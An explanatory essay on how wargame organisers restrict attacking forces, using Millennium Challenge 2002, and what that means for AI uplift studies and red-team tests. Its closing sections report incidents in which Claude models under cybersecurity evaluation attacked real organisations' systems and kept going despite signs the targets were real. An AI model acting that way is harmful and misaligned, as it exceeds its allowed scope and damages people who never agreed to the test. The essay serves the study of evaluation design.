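# Free-play and scripted red teams: what military wargames show about restricting attackers in AI uplift exercises

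## What are free play, scripting and adjudication?

A wargame is a contest between imaginary forces in which people make decisions for each side and then deal with the results. Armies have used wargames since the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reisswitz, wrote rules for representing battlefield manoeuvres. Navies, governments, businesses and computer security teams later adopted them. Whoever runs a wargame must decide how freely the attacking side may choose its moves and who determines what each move achieves.

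In free play, each side chooses its own actions within stated rules and may win or lose. Scripting means fixing a side's actions, or the outcome, in advance or during play. Adjudication means deciding what effect a player's action has. These design choices became a public controversy after Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment whose organisers progressively restricted the force that played the enemy. Researchers now face the same choices when they run uplift exercises, which measure how much an AI system helps people carry out a harmful task.

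### Wargames, exercises and experiments

People use these words loosely, and a single event often serves more than one purpose. McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a text for students at the US Naval War College, reserved the word "wargame" for contests in which all the forces and weapons are simulated, which excludes manoeuvres with real troops and ships. More recent handbooks emphasise decisions. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) opens with a definition in which the players' decisions shape events and are shaped by them. Repeated computer simulations without human players are useful for analysis, but they are not wargames by this definition.

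NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* distinguishes training exercises from wargames by what the organisers want from the participants. In an exercise they generally want to see how well people follow their training, plans and orders, while in a wargame they want people to think for themselves and try something new.

A military experiment tests whether a new idea works, such as a weapon, a doctrine or a way of organising a headquarters. It is only worth running if the idea could fail. According to the Ministry of Defence, German army officers between the world wars played map games with units that Germany did not have, then tried the most promising concepts in the field, using substitutes for the forbidden equipment.

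The same intervention can be harmless in one kind of event and ruin another, depending on the event's purpose. If a ship's crew is learning to fight fires, the instructors need to start one. But if the exercise is meant to test whether an enemy could set the ship on fire, instructors who start the fire themselves invalidate the test.

### One move, from decision to result

Blue is the side whose forces, plans or defences are under test. The opposing force plays the enemy, and military writers also call it Red or OPFOR. The control cell, or white cell, is the staff who run the exercise, issue its rules and usually adjudicate. At the US Naval War College, according to Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, in *War Gamers' Handbook*, this cell includes the game director, the facilitators, the lead analyst, the lead adjudicator and also the sponsor, meaning the senior officer who asked for the game.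 An umpire is a member of the control cell who enforces the rules and judges the results. (The colours are not universal. In the British handbook, white stands for diplomats, aid workers and political organisations.)

"Red team" is a wider term for any group asked to act or think as an attacker to test a plan, a defence or an AI system. Many wargamers would object to such a broad definition. *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms*, a glossary, for instance, distinguishes a red cell, which plays the Red forces, from a red team, whose experts look for weaknesses in plans and ideas. In computer security and AI testing, "red team" covers both jobs.

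An invented game about a port illustrates these roles. Blue must keep the harbour open for ten days so that supply ships can unload, and Red wants to close it. *Tom Mouat Wargaming lecture* (Mouat, 2025) gives the standard layout for a "closed" game, in which the players see only part of the situation. Red and Blue sit in separate rooms, and the umpire keeps a master map between them. The players send orders to the umpire, who sends back reports.

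On the second day, Red's players decide to send eight fishing boats into the channel at night to lay mines. They write this on a move sheet, the form where a team records its action, reasons and intended outcome.

The sheet goes to the control cell, which permits or forbids the move. The control cell considers whether Red has any fishing boats on its list of forces, whether such boats would plausibly be in the area, and whether the move will help answer the sponsor's question or divert the game from it. It then decides to let the boats sail.

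Blue has two patrol craft on duty that night. An umpire judges that they would probably stop about half the boats, rolls dice to allow for luck, and rules that five get through.

Each side then hears a different account of the result. Red learns that five boats laid their mines and three never came back. Blue learns only that its patrols caught three fishing boats carrying mines. Blue's commander must either close the channel to sweep it or leave it open and hope there were only three boats. The commander leaves it open, and a supply ship strikes a mine the next day.

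The organisers could have intervened at any point. The control cell could have refused the boats because the sponsor wanted to study air defence, the umpire could have ruled that the mines were duds, or the director could have put the damaged ship back into service the next morning. McHugh lists such powers as a normal part of the director's job, noting that in some games the director may overturn an umpire's assessment, add new units, or strengthen and weaken forces during play.

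A restriction is any rule, omission or ruling by the organisers that removes an option a real attacker would have. Omissions are the easiest to miss. If nobody thinks to put fishing boats on Red's list, Red never asks for them and the control cell never has to refuse, so the record of the game doesn't show that an attack was left out.

Artificiality is the broader idea, covering any feature of an exercise that differs from reality and can affect the result, whichever side it favours. Banning the boats helps Blue, while sending Red's orders to the umpire on paper helps Red, because Blue has no way to intercept them.

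### The scale from free play to a fixed outcome

Most exercises combine free play with scripting. The Ministry of Defence treats what drives the story as one of several dimensions on which wargames vary, ranging from open-ended play to events scripted beforehand. The port game can run at any of four settings along that scale.

The loosest form is free choice within rules. For example, red may use anything on its list however it likes, but it may not attack before the second day or strike a neutral neighboring country. Since every game has some rules, most of what people call free play is of this kind. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes the ordinary opposing force as an active adversary that is "possibly constrained" by the game's needs.

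The control cell might instead give Red a menu of three attacks: an air raid, a missile strike or a submarine attack. The handbook of Wargame Developments (2019), a British group of wargaming enthusiasts, has an entry for this kind of game, the "Multiple Choice Game". Red still chooses and may still win. But the designers in this case did not think of fishing boats, and Blue can suffer nothing worse than the attacks they did think of.

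In more heavily scripted games, the controllers insert events themselves and there may be no Red team at all. For example, on the second day someone might give Blue's commander a note reporting a mine adrift in the channel. Organisers call such an event an inject, and they keep the schedule of injects in a master scenario events list. O'Reilly's *Sample Zero Trust Master Scenario Events List*, written for computer security teams, is a timeline of scripted events that a moderator feeds into play to make the participants respond. Blue may still respond however it likes, even when the script fully determines what the attacker does.

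In the most heavily scripted exercises, the outcome itself is fixed. If the schedule has troops landing at the port on the sixth day, the harbour will be open that day whatever Red does to it. Red's players may have chosen every move they made up to then, and so had free play on paper, but they could not have won.

The scale is therefore a simplification, because a team's freedom to choose a move and its chance of winning with that move can vary separately. How hard the enemy tries to win also matters. Burns and colleagues describe a type of one-sided game in which control staff represent the enemy's actions without trying to win, mainly so that the players can learn. That enemy is unscripted, but it doesn't oppose Blue as an enemy would in a war.

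The Ministry of Defence warns in its handbook about heavily scripted games. In a training game, too many predetermined events limit what the players can do. In a game meant to produce evidence, organisers who presume an answer can build a game that confirms it. The ministry also expects controllers to make sure that the game meets its objectives, but concedes that it is difficult to do this while respecting the players' decisions.

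### Uplift exercises and who controls them

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. In an uplift exercise, which researchers usually call a human uplift study, people attempt a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without AI.

The basic design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the AI system, while the comparison group attempts the same task without it, typically with web search and other ordinary tools. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group started out more skilled, so a large enough gap in results is evidence that the AI made the difference. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies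 they discussed, 15 used random assignment, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse by an attacker. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing the result as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If 10 people out of 100 finish the task unaided and 20 out of 100 finish it with AI, then U = 2. A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with it. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds but some people with AI do, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI let people do something they couldn't do before. The ratio is less reliable when few people succeed. In groups of 100, one success unaided and two with AI also give U = 2, but the difference could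 easily be luck. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition in which the AI attempts the task alone, because otherwise someone who merely copies the AI's answer looks like a successful collaborator.

The comparison group separates an uplift exercise from ordinary red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system produce harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that ordinary red teaming tends to stop once the harmful output appears, and that its reports rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

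Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists or criminals, so students and professionals stand in for them. Each exercise therefore needs a threat profile, which describes the skill, money, time, team and aims of the attacker it represents. We may learn little about a funded team of specialists with a year to spend from a result for a lone novice with a laptop and a free weekend.

An uplift exercise may have no one with the title of umpire or controller, but people still do those jobs.

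| Job | In a wargame | In an uplift exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Play the attacker | The opposing force | The participants, in both groups |
| Decide what the attacker may try | The control cell | The people who write the tasks |
| Give the attacker time and means | The control cell and the scenario's designers | The people who set the time and choose the permitted tools |
| Rule on what an action achieves | The umpire | The people who score the work |

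The same scale applies to AI uplift exercises. A task that sets a goal and lets participants choose how to reach it is close to free play. A task that prescribes each step is close to a script, and a multiple-choice test is a menu of fixed options. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of task was used. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that AI developers' published summaries often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through an intensive planning exercise.

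The comparison with wargames is inexact because uplift exercises differ in when rulings are made and who is tested. A control cell makes many of its rulings during play, in front of players who can protest. The designers of an uplift exercise make most of theirs before any participant arrives, so a restriction can look like an ordinary part of the task. Most wargames test Blue, and the opposing force is there to apply pressure. An uplift exercise measures the attackers' own performance, so anything that holds them back directly affects the measured result, and it may hold back one group more than the other.

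Some restriction is still unavoidable. Another expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that studies have to narrow the routes to misuse to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on routes nobody examined. Likewise, if the port survives every attack on the list, its defenders have learned about air raids, missiles and submarines but not about fishing boats. What can the result still show when organisers restrict the attackers?

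## What happened to the opposing force in Millennium Challenge 2002, and was the result rigged?

In the first week of the three-week Millennium Challenge 2002, Red, the opposing force, sank much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack and very nearly won. The control cell then brought most of the ships back, took away many of Red's options and eventually scripted an American victory. US Joint Forces Command, which ran the event, admitted the scripting in its final report, and in that sense the result was rigged. But quirks of the simulation had also helped Red's early success by putting the American ships in the wrong place and switching off some of their defences.

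Much of the evidence comes from two generals who disagreed about what had happened. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red. He set out his complaints on 12 August 2002, three days before the event ended, in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Nate Jones requested the document in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive (2024), and the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024 after five agencies had reviewed it. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave his side to reporters on 17 September 2002, in a briefing transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

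### What Joint Forces Command set out to test

Congress ordered an experiment on the problems that American forces would face after 2010, and Joint Forces Command used it to test its own theory of how to fight, called rapid decisive operations. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, explained in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that commanders would work out what held the enemy together and attack that, using diplomacy, economic pressure and information alongside weapons, instead of grinding down the enemy's forces. The hypothesis was that a better headquarters, with a fuller picture of the enemy, would let the American force of 2007 do this against "a determined 2007 enemy". Because the hypothesis specifies a determined enemy, the organisers haven't tested it if they stop the enemy from resisting, however well the American force does.

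Kernan named four main concepts under test:

- The standing joint force headquarters is a permanent core staff of about 55 people, who are ready before a crisis begins.
- Operational net assessment is a shared picture of the enemy's military, political and economic systems and how they depend on one another.
- Effects-based operations means choosing actions for their effect on the enemy's behaviour, not for what they destroy.
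- The joint interagency coordination group is a team of officials from civilian departments who work inside the military headquarters.

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, involved about 13,500 people and cost $250 million. Real troops, ships and aircraft moved at nine sites, while players at 17 others fought in a simulation that joined 42 computer models. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructed the event from the final report and interviews with most of the senior officers. He puts the Blue team at 350 people, under Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and the Red team at 90.

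The scenario was set in 2007. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the southern part of a Middle Eastern country with a weak government, held some disputed islands and had several terrorist groups on his side. Most people took the country to be Iraq or Iran.

Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002) reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the experiment would affect doctrine, training and organisation "like nothing else we've ever done". DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* reported that Kernan had told reporters beforehand that he expected some of the things under test to fail and most to work. The command's own analysis plan left less room for failure. According to the definition Van Riper copied from it, success meant validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it.

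### The promise after Unified Vision 2001

Van Riper already distrusted the command's control cell. In Unified Vision 2001, the previous year's experiment, he had played a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles deep underground. According to Zenko, the control cell told him at a crucial point that Blue had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them.

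Joint Forces Command then told Congress that Unified Vision had validated effects-based operations. Van Riper objected, and the command promised him that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". Kernan repeated the promise in public shortly before the event began: "this is free play. The OPFOR has the ability to win here."

Kernan had picked Van Riper for the job himself. He told Zenko that he wanted a "devious sort of guy", and he got one.

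### The strike on the fleet

On 25 July Blue sent Red a declaration with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. The last demand, according to Zenko, was surrender. Van Riper had twice tried to open talks, without success. The US government had recently announced a policy of striking threats pre-emptively, so he assumed Blue would attack him whatever he did and decided to attack first.

To avoid American eavesdropping, he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to pilots with flashing lights. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, keeping them over land, and saw no reaction from Blue.

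Once the fleet was in range, Red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept their radios off. There were too many for Aegis, the system that tracks incoming missiles and tries to shoot them down. Van Riper said later that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes". Zenko also describes swarms of speedboats loaded with explosives, but Van Riper's own report listed small boats among the weapons that had "minimal effects".

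Accounts differ on how many ships Red sank. Zenko gives 19, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, which carry marines and their landing craft. Jones, who wrote up the declassified report for the *Washington Post*, also gives 19 in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. In OODA Loop's *preparing to fail*, Red sinks all 16 ships in the fleet.

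Van Riper's report contains two more counts of the ships lost. A retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged what the missiles would have done, and listed losses that included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control cell ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. That fits Jones's account, in which an adjudicator decided that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare and refloated all but four ships. The difference between 16 and 19 is harder to explain. Neither Zenko nor Jones says whether the 19 includes the cruiser *Antietam*, which the retired officer later took off the list.

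The gap between the expert's estimate and the control cell's figure matters more than the gap between 16 and 19, because the expert was estimating damage, while the control cell, according to Van Riper, worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (the JTF, or joint task force, was Blue's whole force).

Kernan told Zenko that he hadn't had much choice. Real troops were waiting for orders at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and at Fort Irwin. Their landing was a central part of the event, and they would have had nothing to land from if the simulated fleet had stayed sunk.

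Gary Anderson, a retired Marine colonel who served on the Red team, and Dave Dilegge write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the control cell restored the fleet several times, taking capabilities away from Red each time, until Blue could compete. They also say the controllers promised that the analysis would record the earlier runs, but it didn't. Van Riper doesn't describe repeated restorations, but he did write that the control cell kept overruling the models throughout the event, for air and land forces as well as ships.

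### What had helped Red

Kernan admitted to reporters that Red had sunk the fleet, but he said that the fleet should never have been where it was. The real ships had to keep to fixed lanes, away from commercial traffic. When the organisers linked the live ships to the simulation, the simulated fleet jumped to match. Ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon, far enough out for their defences to work, were now just off Red's shore. Kernan said that was "about the time" Red attacked.

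The navy's model of its ships' self-defence systems also failed. It assumed open sea with only enemies in it, so in crowded waters the simulated ships began attacking airliners and merchant vessels. The operators shut that part of the model off. Kernan thought the shutdown might explain some of the ships lost to cruise missiles, though he hadn't yet looked into it.

Van Riper himself reported a third fault. Because of a flaw in how the models fitted together, some of Blue's missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired navy officer recounted the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles, and only one ship, the *Antietam*, came off the list, so this fault made little difference. But the recount didn't correct for the ships' positions or for the defences that should have stopped the other missiles. This one attack therefore can't show how many ships a properly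 placed and defended fleet would have lost.

Some of the control cell's restrictions may also have helped Red here. The controllers had let Blue's ships sail into the Gulf unopposed before play began, which spared them from mines on the way in but also left them within Red's reach on the first day.

The finding that Blue's staff didn't anticipate the strike holds up better. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, told the same briefing that operational net assessment was supposed to show Blue everything, and that "obviously, it failed". The controllers could see the strike coming. Blue's commander suspected it, but his staff had no idea. The simulation passed some surveillance reports to Blue late, which may account for part of this. But Blue also had a written warning, an American intelligence summary of 15 July quoted by Van Riper. It described Red's flights over water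 as consistent with training to hit an important US target with missiles from ships and aircraft almost simultaneously. Moving the ships further out wouldn't have changed how the staff read that summary.

### How the control cell restricted Red

Van Riper's report lists 22 complaints, and for nearly all of them he rated how much the problem would harm any assessment of the concepts. He called the ratings subjective, and he could see only Red's side of the game. He rated five as minor or minimal, including a complaint that a simulated news service favoured Blue. The table gives his main complaints about restrictions and the reasons he says the control cell offered for them.

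| What the control cell did | Reason given | Van Riper's rating of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Barred attacks on Blue's forces before play began | Blue could not change its opening orders in the interval | Moderate |
| Barred Red from starting major attacks at night | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| Limited Red's ballistic missiles to set firing times | The simulation was linked to real systems | Significant |
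| Refused two requests to have Blue aircraft shot down | In one case, a computer short of memory could not change the deployment plan | Moderate to significant |
| Refused chemical weapons | Out of character, and later too highly classified | Significant |
| Cut Blue's ship losses to four | Blue needed enough ships to continue | No grade, but he said that assessments based on the two counts would differ |
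| Took over command of Red and ordered radars on | Blue was not ready for its landing | Very significant |
| Scripted a surrender on two islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |
| Scripted the whereabouts of Red's commander | Blue's sensors could not find him | Very significant |

The first five restrictions in the table barred Red from particular moves but did not dictate what it did instead. Red had planned to spend the 17 days before play laying mines and firing on American ships from unidentified merchant vessels, and the control cell allowed neither. Red also asked to have terrorists shoot down one of the airliners bringing in Blue's troops, and later a tanker aircraft. The control cell refused, so Blue could plan as if everything would arrive on time.

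The night rule is less clear. Zenko writes that neither side could start an attack at night. Messages Van Riper reproduced show three versions of the rule within a few days. Under the 29 July version, Red's ground forces could not start combat "but Blue may". Van Riper thought the changes themselves did little harm, but he said nobody should use the results of the night fighting to judge the concepts.

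The organisers gave several reasons for not letting Red use chemical weapons. On 29 July Van Riper said that he would use nerve agent the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director replied that this didn't fit the character he was playing. When Red's staff asked again on 1 August, the controllers said that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the event. Kernan told reporters that troops facing a contaminated landing ground would have waited or gone elsewhere, and that there was no time in the schedule for either.

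Cash repeated the argument about character, saying that his staff had built a persona for the rogue general and that some of what Van Riper wanted to do made no sense for it. But Van Riper says the persona he played came from Cash's directorate and included a readiness to use chemical weapons if Blue's ground forces attacked the mainland. They can't both be right about the persona, but Kernan's explanation doesn't depend on it.

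The biggest change came on 29 July, the sixth day, when the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. One message that day was an order for Red's air defence units to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". A transmitting radar gives away its position, so the order made the units easy to find and destroy. The controllers would turn off any that Blue still missed. Zenko adds that the control cell forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops.

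Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

After that the control cell dictated outcomes as well as moves. On 5 August it had Red script the surrender of its troops on two of four disputed islands, so that Blue would need to attack only the other two. Van Riper wrote that the designers might have made Red too strong, that operational net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or that the simulation might have left Red with more troops than it should have had by then. Because the surrender was scripted, it was impossible to tell which explanation was right.

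The control cell also had to help Blue find Red's commander. Red had put his location into the simulation on 1 August, but Blue's sensors couldn't find him. From 5 August, the controllers scripted his location each day until a special operations raid killed him, on schedule, on 9 August.

### The case for Joint Forces Command

Kernan began his defence by distinguishing an exercise from an experiment. In an exercise, he said, troops practise existing doctrine with existing equipment, and evaluators check them against known standards. An experiment tests a hypothesis about the future. Its opposing force thinks freely, but the organisers sometimes have to interfere so that every part of the test takes place. Kernan thought Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise, and that much of what Van Riper said was valid on those terms but based on an incomplete view of the event.

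The distinction is real, but it works against Kernan, because a hypothesis about beating a determined enemy needs an enemy who can win. Van Riper drew the same line and put the event on the other side of it: he concluded that the command could present it only as a training exercise. (The command's usage was no guide. Months earlier the Joint Warfighting Center's *Pamphlet for Future Joint Operations* (2002) had called it "Exercise MILLENNIUM CHALLENGE 2002".)

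Kernan's practical argument is stronger. With the war in Afghanistan under way, the services needed their aircraft, and he had the C-17 transports for only 36 hours. A commander in a real war could wait for bad conditions to pass, but if Kernan had waited, he would have lost his landing and wasted thousands of people's time. He also said Van Riper was "a pretty slick fellow" who knew exactly when Blue would have to do certain things. If so, the live schedule gave Red an advantage a real enemy wouldn't have had.

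The messages in Van Riper's report support Kernan's account of the motive. On the evening of 29 July, a controller wrote to Red's staff that they had worked most of the day to set conditions for Blue, which was "up against a real world event". The controller seems to have been concerned with a flight schedule rather than with protecting a theory.

But a 36-hour window can't explain restrictions that lasted 12 days. Van Riper says the controllers scripted the surrender on the islands because Blue lacked the forces to attack all four, not because of aircraft schedules. The live landing also didn't require the control cell to reveal, a week later, the Red commander's location to Blue.

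Kernan also defended some of the scripting. He admitted that the organisers had forced a risky raid on a weapons site before Blue was ready. They wanted to see whether the staff could take in new intelligence, make a decision and issue orders quickly, and he said the raid's success mattered less. This is reasonable, because the staff had to do real planning even though the controllers had arranged the emergency. We can use the raid to judge how fast the staff worked, as long as we don't also count it as a victory.

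He rejected the main charge, saying "We did not preconceive anything." His own command's final report later came close to contradicting him. Zenko quotes its finding that Red's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". According to the report, the scripting ensured a Blue victory and set up the next phase, in which Blue would practise what happens after the fighting. The report also acknowledged that the early rule changes had caused confusion and might have favoured Blue.

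Few people outside the military could have read this at the time, because the 752-page report was not released until years later. The release date is more likely 2012 than 2010, since Jones gives 2012 and Zenko gives 2010 in one place but ten years after the event in another. The admission also fits poorly with the report's opening summary, hosted by the Hoover Institution, which calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

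The evidence that Blue's victory was planned from the start is weaker. Van Riper himself dated the preordained result to "at least 31 July", a week into play. A control cell with a finished script is unlikely to have let Red sink the fleet, and the messages of 29 July read like improvisation. Blue did start with advantages, because the control cell had let it use weapons that the Pentagon would not have by 2007, while requiring strict proof for every capability Red requested. These advantages made a Blue victory more likely but did not guarantee it.

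Zenko thinks both sides had made up their minds beforehand. Joint Forces Command and the office of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, were determined to validate the ideas behind their plans for the military. Van Riper thought those ideas dangerous, feared that commanders would soon use them in Iraq, and set out to win outright to expose them. He also doubted that the command would keep its promise of fair play. This is a reason to check his account against others, as Zenko did, but it doesn't make his complaints false. The command confirmed the most serious one, about the scripted ending.

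### Which findings survive

The exercise gives the weakest support to claims about weapons. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusions from Blue's success in shooting down ballistic missiles. Blue fired 117 interceptors of a kind that the navy would not have until 2008, and then only 50 of them. The general in charge of the air and space forces told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of Red's air defences. He may have meant earlier strikes. But from 29 July the control cell was ordering Red's radars to transmit so that Blue could hit them, and it was ready to switch off any that survived, so beating those defences is very little evidence of how well stealth works.

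The evidence for operational net assessment has a similar problem. Cash told reporters that Blue's commander had used it to choose a small special operations raid over a much larger conventional attack, and that Red's leader lost much of his support after Blue removed certain key people. But Van Riper, describing what seems to be the same operation, says the information came from a special operations team inside the control cell, which passed it straight to Blue's staff. He says the organisers connected it to the assessment's database afterwards, then scripted the intelligence for a second raid so that the targets would all be in one place. The surprise attack on the fleet, where the concept failed, is much better evidence because nobody in the control cell arranged it.

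Van Riper's criticisms of Blue also need care. He criticized Blue's methods for making almost no use of propaganda or other information operations. Control staff later told him that Blue had produced plenty of material. For some reason, nobody had passed it on to Red.

The findings about Blue's headquarters are the most secure because they did not depend on Red losing. When the staff who had trained for the event went to Afghanistan in June, another army corps took over with less than two weeks' notice, and Kernan said that the standing headquarters team got it ready in days instead of weeks or months. The commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and officers while flying across the country, apart from about 15 minutes when he moved from the aircraft to a ship. These findings do not show how the same headquarters system would cope if an enemy attacked it. Kernan also pointed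 out that everyone in the experiment had matching equipment, which the real services did not.

Kernan was more modest about the results than some people around him. He said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward for approval. Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for operational net assessment didn't exist yet. That leaves the standing headquarters and the interagency group, the concepts that depend least on how well Red fought. Yet Zenko reports that senior officials told the press all 11 of the event's major concepts had been validated. Anderson and Dilegge say a similar claim by Kernan's deputy made Van Riper go public. The trade magazine SIGNAL also wrote that the event had "tested and validated" new concepts.

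Myers concluded that American forces could not yet carry out rapid decisive operations on the scale the command wanted, but could do so within the decade if the Pentagon adopted the command's recommendations. The last two weeks of play can't support that forecast, because by then Red could no longer win. They also don't show that Van Riper would have won a fair fight. The final report attributed Blue's success mostly to having more and better forces, which might also have beaten a Red that was free to fight back.

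## Why do controllers restrict the attacker, and when is a script the better choice?

Kernan had his transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so he had a fair reason to stop Red from delaying the landing. Most exercises have constraints like this. Controllers also restrict attackers to protect people, keep secrets, make sure everyone gets to practise, and let analysts compare one run with another. A script is the better choice when the organisers already know what they want people to practise or compare. It doesn't help them find out what an enemy might do, because it contains only their own ideas.

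### Keeping people safe

Some naval exercise rules restrict the attacker to prevent fatal accidents. *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, published by the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, describes how opposing submarines keep to separate depth bands so that they can't collide, which changes the range at which their sonar can detect each other. Aircraft playing anti-ship missiles must stay above a set altitude near the aircraft carrier unless its air controller agrees otherwise, so they don't approach as real missiles would. These rules are worth keeping, but analysts shouldn't use such exercises to estimate sonar ranges or judge missile defences.

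People outside the exercise need protection even more, because they never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude AI models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information by any method. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but they didn't limit where it could look. Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests noticed until Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 runs in July 2026. In one incident, a model's malicious code ran on 15 real computers.

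Anthropic had removed the safeguards that normally block such attacks so that it could measure everything the models could do. That was reasonable, but it made the boundary around the test more important. Unlike most of the restrictions on Van Riper, a boundary of this kind keeps the attack away from people outside the test while leaving the attacker free to try anything inside.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked outside testers to isolate their tests from the internet by default and to state which targets are off limits. It wants them to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access, whereas a false description gives the model a reason to treat a real system as part of the game.

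A written rule may not be enough, though. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. One model was much less likely to proceed when given clues that the attack was unauthorised, while another mostly carried on until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unmistakable. These are a company's findings about its own models, and an independent investigation had yet to report, but they support isolating the test as well as writing down its limits.

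### Secrets, money and time

The controllers gave secrecy as one reason for refusing Van Riper chemical weapons, and it restricts ordinary wargames too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, reviewed the Defense Department's analytical wargames in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023). Officials told its auditors that outside organisations hired to run games often couldn't get the classified information they needed, and that participants could draw false conclusions as a result. The organisation running one game didn't know about certain underwater capabilities, so it couldn't rule properly on the players' moves.

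Time and staff are also scarce. The Naval War College told GAO that it could meet about 40 per cent of the demand for its wargames. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, which direct American military operations in a region or a field such as space, said they lacked the resources for the wargaming they needed.

Live exercises are harder still to extend or repeat. In 2019 the 2nd Marine Division sent a force of 12,000 from North Carolina to the California desert for a free-play exercise. The division also had to keep 85 per cent of its equipment ready in case of a real emergency. After that much effort, organisers can't easily let the enemy end the exercise on the first day.

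### Making sure everyone gets to practise

The desert base, at Twentynine Palms, also runs some of the Marine Corps' most tightly controlled training. Captain Michael Hanson, an infantry instructor there from 2017 to 2020, described it in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021). In one live-fire drill, a unit has to coordinate mortars, artillery, aeroplanes and helicopters while its infantry advances on an objective. In a real battle, one of these weapons might be enough to destroy the target. But the controllers, nicknamed Coyotes, don't count the target as destroyed until the unit has used every weapon properly and the infantry has arrived. Marines call such a target the "Titanium BMP", after a Soviet-designed armoured vehicle, because it survives several direct hits from the air.

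The controllers treat casualties similarly. They declare a marine wounded and make his unit call for an evacuation and get him to the vehicle, then declare him healthy and return him to the unit. This is unrealistic, but it lets the unit practise an evacuation without the marine missing the rest of the training.

In free play, the event an organiser wants to test may never happen. In the summer of 2019, a free-play exercise at the same base set six rifle companies against one. According to Hanson, the opposing companies never met, because artillery and aircraft kept destroying them first. The exercise taught a valuable lesson about hiding from aircraft, but it would not have shown an organiser how rifle companies fight each other.

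The problem gets worse when the thing being tested comes late in a plan. Suppose Blue must win three battles before it gets there, with an even chance of winning each:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

Only one run in eight would reach the test, so the organisers should expect to run the whole exercise about 80 times to see it ten times. They could do far fewer runs by starting Blue after the third battle, as long as nobody then claims that Blue would have got that far.

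Scripts also have a drawback in training. Marines preparing to defend a position in the live-fire course knew that nobody would attack them, so they dug holes that anyone could see. Hanson thought this taught them bad habits, which showed when they faced an enemy who did attack.

### Comparing one run with another

To compare two plans, or two AI systems, analysts need to test them on the same problem. Free play makes this difficult because each decision changes the situation for the next. If Red makes ten decisions with three options each, it can follow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences, not counting Blue's responses or dice rolls. Two runs may end differently because one plan was better, because Red made a different choice on the second day, or because somebody was lucky.

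Anthropic's investigation shows how misleading a single run can be. Of the three models in the July disclosure, only the newest stopped attacking after it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. But when its researchers restarted the newest model from points within the same run, the model usually continued the attack, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. This check isn't possible in an exercise with 12,000 marines, who can't be returned to an earlier point to decide again.

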